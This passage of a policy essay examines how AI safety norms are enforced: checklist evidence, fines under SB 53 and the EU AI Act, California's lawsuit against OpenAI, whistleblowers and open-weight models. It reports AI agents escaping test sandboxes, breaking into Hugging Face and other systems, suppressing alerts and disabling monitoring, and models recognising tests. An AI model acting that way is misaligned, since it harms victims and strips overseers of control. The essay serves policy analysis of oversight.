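The 2009 figures and the Ontario complication rates come from Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, and the Ontario death rate comes from NEJM Journal Watch. Ontario's hospitals performed more than 100,000 procedures in each period, so the study would almost certainly have detected a fall in deaths of nearly half, like the one in 2009, but it could have missed a fall of around a tenth.

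One explanation is that Ontario's staff didn't really use the checklist. In an editorial, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted hospitals' claims of near-perfect compliance, The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* also reports gaps in the operations that researchers watched. But deaths fell in the 2009 study even though teams there skipped some items too, so skipped items alone can't explain the difference. It may have mattered more whether the checklist got surgeons and nurses talking, which a legal requirement can't easily make happen.

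Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate afterwards, although the patients were different. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* studied a Chilean hospital where the odds of dying fell by almost 30%, and suggests that checklists help most where care still falls short of the best.

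The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time could account for some of the fall. Ontario's study had the same weakness. A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed effects.

If Ontario's staff treated the check as a formality, a law that makes every AI developer run one could achieve full compliance but do little for safety. If Ontario had less room to improve, the same law could help a lot at developers with poor practices and hardly at all at the best ones. We can't tell from the studies which explanation is right, but under either one the compliance rate is a bad measure of benefit.

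### Keeping a check from becoming a formality

Automatic triggers and reserved capacity help most to make a check happen regularly, because nobody has to argue for each test. Keeping the check meaningful depends more on people, especially a signer who can refuse without risking their job and an auditor who watches what staff do instead of asking them. The checklist studies give reason to doubt self-reported compliance, but they didn't test any of these remedies. The pollution audits in Gujarat are better evidence for independent rechecking, though it was only one of several changes made there.

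Checks are also easier to evaluate in medicine than in AI. Urbach and colleagues could count deaths across more than 200,000 operations. At 30 launches a year, AI developers would need more than 6,000 years to produce as many cases, and nobody wants to observe the worst outcomes even once. Patients also don't change their behaviour to suit a surgical checklist, whereas models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

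However, developers can test the gate itself in a way that hospitals can't. An auditor could submit a saved model with a known fault, such as a habit of hiding its mistakes, as an ordinary release candidate without telling the reviewers. If they approve it, the gate isn't working, and the company finds out before a dangerous model reaches anyone. The auditor could repeat this a few times a year, with a different fault each time so that staff don't learn what to look for.

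## What does it cost a developer to break a norm?

Skipping a safety check can save a developer weeks. American state laws allow fines of one to three million dollars per violation, which is very little for a company with tens of billions in revenue. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it doesn't appear to have fined one yet. The most serious case so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, rests on consumer-protection and nuisance law rather than the new AI statutes.

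### The fines on paper

SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes them for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaching their own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so a company hacked by an AI agent can't sue under this section.

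| Law | Largest fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court |
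| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it is the first state AI safety law to require an outside audit. Unless a federal law overrides it first, large developers will have to commission an audit every year from January 2028 and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. But a developer that skipped its first audit would face a fine of at most $1 million.

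Both older state laws started with much higher maximum fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU's fine also covers developers that obstruct an investigation. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a formal request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses to let officials evaluate a model. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company that depends on one flagship model, losing the European market could easily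 cost more than the fine.

### When would a fine deter?

In a hypothetical example, a developer has turnover of $1.25 billion every week, or $65 billion a year. It can run a required test, which delays a launch by a week, or skip the test and launch on time. The delay would permanently lose it 5% of that week's turnover, or $62.5 million. The company cares only about money and knows its chance of being fined. If fined, it pays the maximum for one violation and suffers no other loss.

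If *D* is the cost of the delay, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of paying it, the fine deters only when

p × F > D, or p > D / F.

Even a certain $1 million fine can't deter this company, because three hours of delay would cost it more. California would have to prove 63 separate violations to make skipping the test more expensive than running it, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations. A single fine at either of the original maximums, $10 million and $30 million, would also have been too small.

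A fine of 3% of turnover is $1.95 billion. If delay costs $62.5 million, the fine deters a developer when the chance of paying it exceeds 62.5 / 1,950, or about 3.2%. That threshold would be the same for a company of any size, because both the fine and the cost of delay grow in proportion to turnover.

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. A full independent evaluation often needs 20 business days, or about four weeks. A delay that long costs $250 million, so the chance of a fine has to exceed 12.8% for the test to be worth running. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, but a regulator might well impose only a tenth of that, or $195 million, for a first offence. That is less than the four-week delay would cost, so the company would skip the test even if it were sure to be caught.

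Real companies also have reasons to comply that this calculation leaves out. Many follow a law because it is the law, and a finding that a developer broke its own safety framework could help victims who sue it later. The 5% is also a guess, since customers might wait a week or switch permanently to a rival. But the gap between $1 million and $62.5 million is so large that the assumptions would have to be badly wrong for SB 53's fine to matter much by itself.

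*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), however, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, which lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Small fines may be enough to get companies to publish documents, since publishing takes little effort, but they are much less suited to making a company delay a launch.

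### Enforcement so far

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act appears to have produced a fine against a frontier developer by early December 2026. Within weeks of gaining its powers, the EU's AI Office began by sending more than 30 companies formal requests about training-data summaries. This is a sensible start, because a missing summary is easy to spot and a company that ignores the request commits a second violation. But the requests don't show how the office would handle a dispute over whether a developer tested a model properly.

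In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked for the law to also require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but breaking the new rule would still cost very little unless legislators also raised the maximum fine.

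Criminal law doesn't fit well either. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). But the act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agents to break in.

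Regulators have therefore turned to general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In August, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At the end of September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It typically obtains an order that forbids the conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. So the inquiry may cost developers little at first but make later violations much more expensive.

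### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The complaint makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society, according to International Business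 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Neither claim is under SB 53, and the state has requested the older law's penalties. Bonta probably had two reasons for not using SB 53. The state's emergency office had already decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, which would have undermined a claim that it broke the reporting rule. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for fines, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. He could have tried to show that OpenAI breached its published framework, but that would have required detailed internal evidence, and he says OpenAI has withheld much of what he asked for.

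The state wants the following:

- court orders that stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance
- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of profits from the alleged violations

The penalty could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement separately, the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial court had counted misleading communications separately.

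The court orders probably matter more. If Bonta wins, a judge could set requirements for containing and monitoring OpenAI's tests, and the company would be in contempt of court if it ignored them. No U.S. regulator has that kind of control over a developer's internal testing.

Much of the dispute concerns what OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The company reported these incidents itself. They aren't confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been minor. But in September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency even when it wasn't sure an incident was significant, so it will have to explain the difference between the two counts.

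Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", plus blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages exchanged with outsiders. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

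OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the major labs have found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

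Pusateri is right that Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents too, but that isn't a defence, and OpenAI's staff had seen warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Still, his objection raises a problem with incentives. OpenAI found many of these incidents by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have had less to hand over. Other developers may look less carefully if the case punishes OpenAI for what it found, but they will have a reason to disclose more if it punishes the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. The legal complaint alleges both unsafe testing and deception, so a settlement that doesn't distinguish between them could easily discourage developers from looking for incidents.

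### New York City's hiring-audit law

A legal requirement can also fail because nobody checks compliance. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

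In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. These employers may use no such tool, may think their tool is exempt or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

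The regulator wasn't detecting much non-compliance either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

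Complaints were never likely to work well in New York, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The public is even less likely to notice that an AI developer cut a biology test short. Frontier regulators have a big advantage in that there are only a few companies to watch, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each had published its framework and model reports. But SB 53 shares the weakness that did the most damage in New York, because developers are the first to decide whether an update counts as a new model or an incident counts as critical. Unless the state has staff who can question those decisions, the chance of a fine could be well below the 3.2% in the example.

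### Insurance, customers and investors

Insurance does little to enforce safety norms today, because insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk rather than price it. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Such exclusions apply to careful and careless developers alike. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to cover potential claims because they couldn't get enough insurance. Insurers could do more to enforce norms if they learned to tell a good safety programme from a bad one, and audit reports would help them do so. Charging more when a developer had poor monitoring would make bad practice expensive every year, even without a prosecution.

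Corporate customers have more influence. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for security certificates before signing a contract, and frontier developers supply them. But these certificates mainly concern how a supplier protects customers' data. They don't cover whether a red team had enough time with the latest model, so corporate purchasing affects developers' security today but has little effect on the other norms. A bank could also demand an independent safety assessment, and if several big customers did so at once, developers would probably comply quickly.

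Government purchasing has a strong influence on developers, but it doesn't always reward caution. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but it lost government business because it had kept a restriction. Public contracts would support the norms only if they required testing and audits.

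Disclosure to investors has had a weak effect so far. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta must describe material risks in their annual reports, and shareholders can sue if those statements are misleading, but one skipped evaluation is unlikely to be material for companies that large. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money privately, from investors who can ask hard questions but don't publish the answers. Laws against securities fraud apply to private sales too, so a lawsuit like California's makes it riskier to tell investors that safeguards are sound when staff know otherwise. Going public would require these companies to make regular disclosures and expose them to many more potential plaintiffs.

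Lawsuits over harm already put pressure on OpenAI. Eight states sued it in October over ChatGPT's alleged effects on users, and Reuters counts more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases concern what the product did rather than whether OpenAI followed a safety framework. But plaintiffs could prove negligence more easily if they showed that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

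### Employees who speak up

Protecting whistleblowers makes every other penalty more likely. In the example above, skipping a week-long test would stop being worthwhile if an employee's report raised the chance of a maximum EU fine from 2% to 5%. No such increase would make a $1 million fine enough to deter the developer.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have applied since January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer can't prevent a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities endanger public health or safety, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and recover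 legal fees. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual report with anonymised information about whistleblowers' disclosures.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments to the bill removed contractors. An engineer who works on product launches and sees a colleague switch off a monitor might not be protected. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the State Senate, has no section on whistleblowers, although the state's general employment law offers some protection.

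The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. KPMG describes it as covering reports to an authority, and an outside evaluator working in a developer's office isn't one. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October involves communication with an outside evaluator. Whatever the truth about those dismissals, an employee in California who wants the law's protection is safer reporting a concern to the attorney general, whose office has publicly asked for information about OpenAI, than to an evaluator.

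## Do the norms reach smaller, open-weight and non-US developers?

SB 53's fines and whistleblower protections apply only to the developers it covers. Frontier safety laws determine coverage mainly by the amount of computing power used in training, and several Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier using far less computing power than the thresholds. These companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models, and nobody can recall them.

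### What the thresholds miss

A threshold sets a number on some measure and puts extra duties on whoever exceeds it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, show that it has become a poor guide to capability. Epoch's capability scores come from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

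| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Closed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Closed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Open |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Open |

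Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computing power. The Grok figure is little better than a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap. Both Chinese models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's 10^26, and GPT-5 also appears to fall below California's. The Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold, but California's legislature would have to change the law to cover a model below the state's. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a state agency will report every year from 2027 on whether the law should change. Carnegie also notes that in US government tests, DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American ones.

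Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably somewhat longer.

A company can also stay below a threshold by building on someone else's model. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which no law in its comparison counts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators cannot independently check the training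 figures that developers report.

Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That would include models four months behind, and it wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient. But it is harder to write into law, because a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it had tested the finished version, and a rival's launch could change whether it was covered. A law could keep training compute as the early trigger and add a capability test for models that fall below the compute threshold but come close to the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that any federal law should let an agency adjust who is covered, since Congress can take years to amend a statute.

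### What still works once the weights are public

Documentation works as well for an open-weight model as for a closed one. Moonshot published a detailed technical report with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Outside testing becomes easier after the weights are released, because testers can use the exact model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, but by then the developer can no longer withhold the model.

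Evaluation before release also works for open-weight models, but it is harder because other people can strip out the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can test the product that customers will use, including its filters, while the developer of an open-weight model has to test what it could do after someone has retrained it not to refuse requests. A red team that only tries prompts would learn very little about that. The developer also has to allow for better tools in the future, because it can't reverse the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers and opening the weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks.

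Monitoring mostly fails for open-weight models. The developer sees what happens on its own service but not what people do with downloaded copies, so it may never learn of an incident that it would have had to report. It also can't fix much after release. Anthropic could add another filter to Fable 5 after its launch, but if Moonshot published a safer version of Kimi K3, it couldn't make anyone switch, and someone planning an attack would keep the old one. A regulator that ordered the model off the market couldn't stop people from using their copies either.

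A recent test suggests how much it could matter whether the norms reach open-weight and non-US developers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Companies that host open models could do some of the missing monitoring. Seven providers were offering Kimi K3 through one marketplace almost immediately, according to Willison (2026). K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause's purpose seems commercial, but Moonshot could also use these agreements to require hosts to screen for misuse and report incidents.

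That would leave people who run the model themselves. Few can do so with Kimi K3 today, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, far more than a home computer has. But this protection is temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. They could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals unlocks fewer dangerous capabilities. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also propose that society at large prepare, which in cybersecurity would mean getting fixes to users faster.

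Closed developers' precautions allow time for that preparation. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes, "Proprietary restraint only holds until Open Source (OS) catches up". If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking skills, one could match OpenAI's Astra by about April 2027. So the norms are still useful when some developers ignore them, but part of their benefit is a delay, which only helps if people use it to prepare.

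### What Chinese developers promise and test

At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats them as a national security threat. Tech Policy Press explains that Chinese companies have practical reasons to publish weights, since openness attracts investment and talent, and a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve users while training the next model.

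They have published much less about how they would handle danger. The five companies with published safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index were all American or American-owned. Chinese companies have made promises, though. Several signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 that largely mirror those made elsewhere, according to Longterm Wiki. Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety.)

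Outside bodies also do some testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs a safety benchmark and works with the alliance to get companies to take part. When it began in April 2024, the benchmark covered whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. An update in early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and the newsletter ChinAI saw this as part of a narrowing trend. The 2026 round looks broader again, since it assesses how independently models can write code, according to ChinAI. State-affiliated researchers have also published unflattering results, finding that most coding models they tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

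China's guidance has moved further than its binding law. In 2025 its leading AI standards body, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads it as a sign of growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

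Export control may be the exception. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models that used 10^26 training operations, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold. Accounts differ on whether these tests apply to every model. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times) reports that they apply only to models trained on "important data". Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

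The restrictions were still a draft when public consultation closed on 15 November, but a temporary duty to register relevant exports took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account linked to state media and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

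Registration involves no safety test, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, according to the state-run Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the ministry cites misuse and human control of AI as reasons for the controls, and a compulsory step before weights go abroad is a natural point at which to require an evaluation later. Unlike a fixed number of operations, the top-ten test also keeps up with the field without being revised.

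### Korea's law and the G7's questionnaire

South Korea has put some of the norms into binding law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to prepare for safety incidents. Larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea for the regulator to contact. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, so the law misses the same efficient models as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), an even weaker deterrent than SB 53's.

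The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework since February 2025. It asks developers a common set of questions about how they identify, test and manage risks, and publishes the answers. The framework has no compute threshold, so small companies can take part, and the common questions make the answers easier to compare. But participation is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices.

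### Do the duties favour large firms or drive models away?

The revenue threshold largely answers critics' concern that these laws protect the biggest companies by costing small firms a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales but 10% at one with $50 million. Under SB 53, however, the smaller company would owe only a short report.

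A threshold can also discourage growth. Brookings describes a worry that companies will stay just under 10^26 operations or restructure to avoid the $500 million revenue line. In the example, crossing that line would cost 1% of revenue, which seems too little to deter a fast-growing company. A compulsory audit or a month's delay for outside testing would be a bigger burden and make the worry more serious.

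The other concern is that developers will release models elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation.

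Most of that regulation was data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act caused any delays. The UK has broadly similar data protection laws but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to AI. If so, clear guidance could prevent many delays without weakening the law.

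Delays have also become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026, although several models went only to selected customers. Companies may have become better at compliance, or regulators may have made the rules clearer. If either explanation is right, some of the burden of a new rule is probably temporary.

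The study can't settle the argument about frontier safety duties. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until after that period ended. GovAI had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulation for a delay it wanted anyway. Because the study compares Europe with the US, it would miss a safety test that delayed a launch everywhere. It covers only four large American developers, so it can't show whether the rules burden small firms or keep Chinese models out.

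GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access to AI models more than European regulation does. US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable 5 and the version of Mythos it offered to selected customers.
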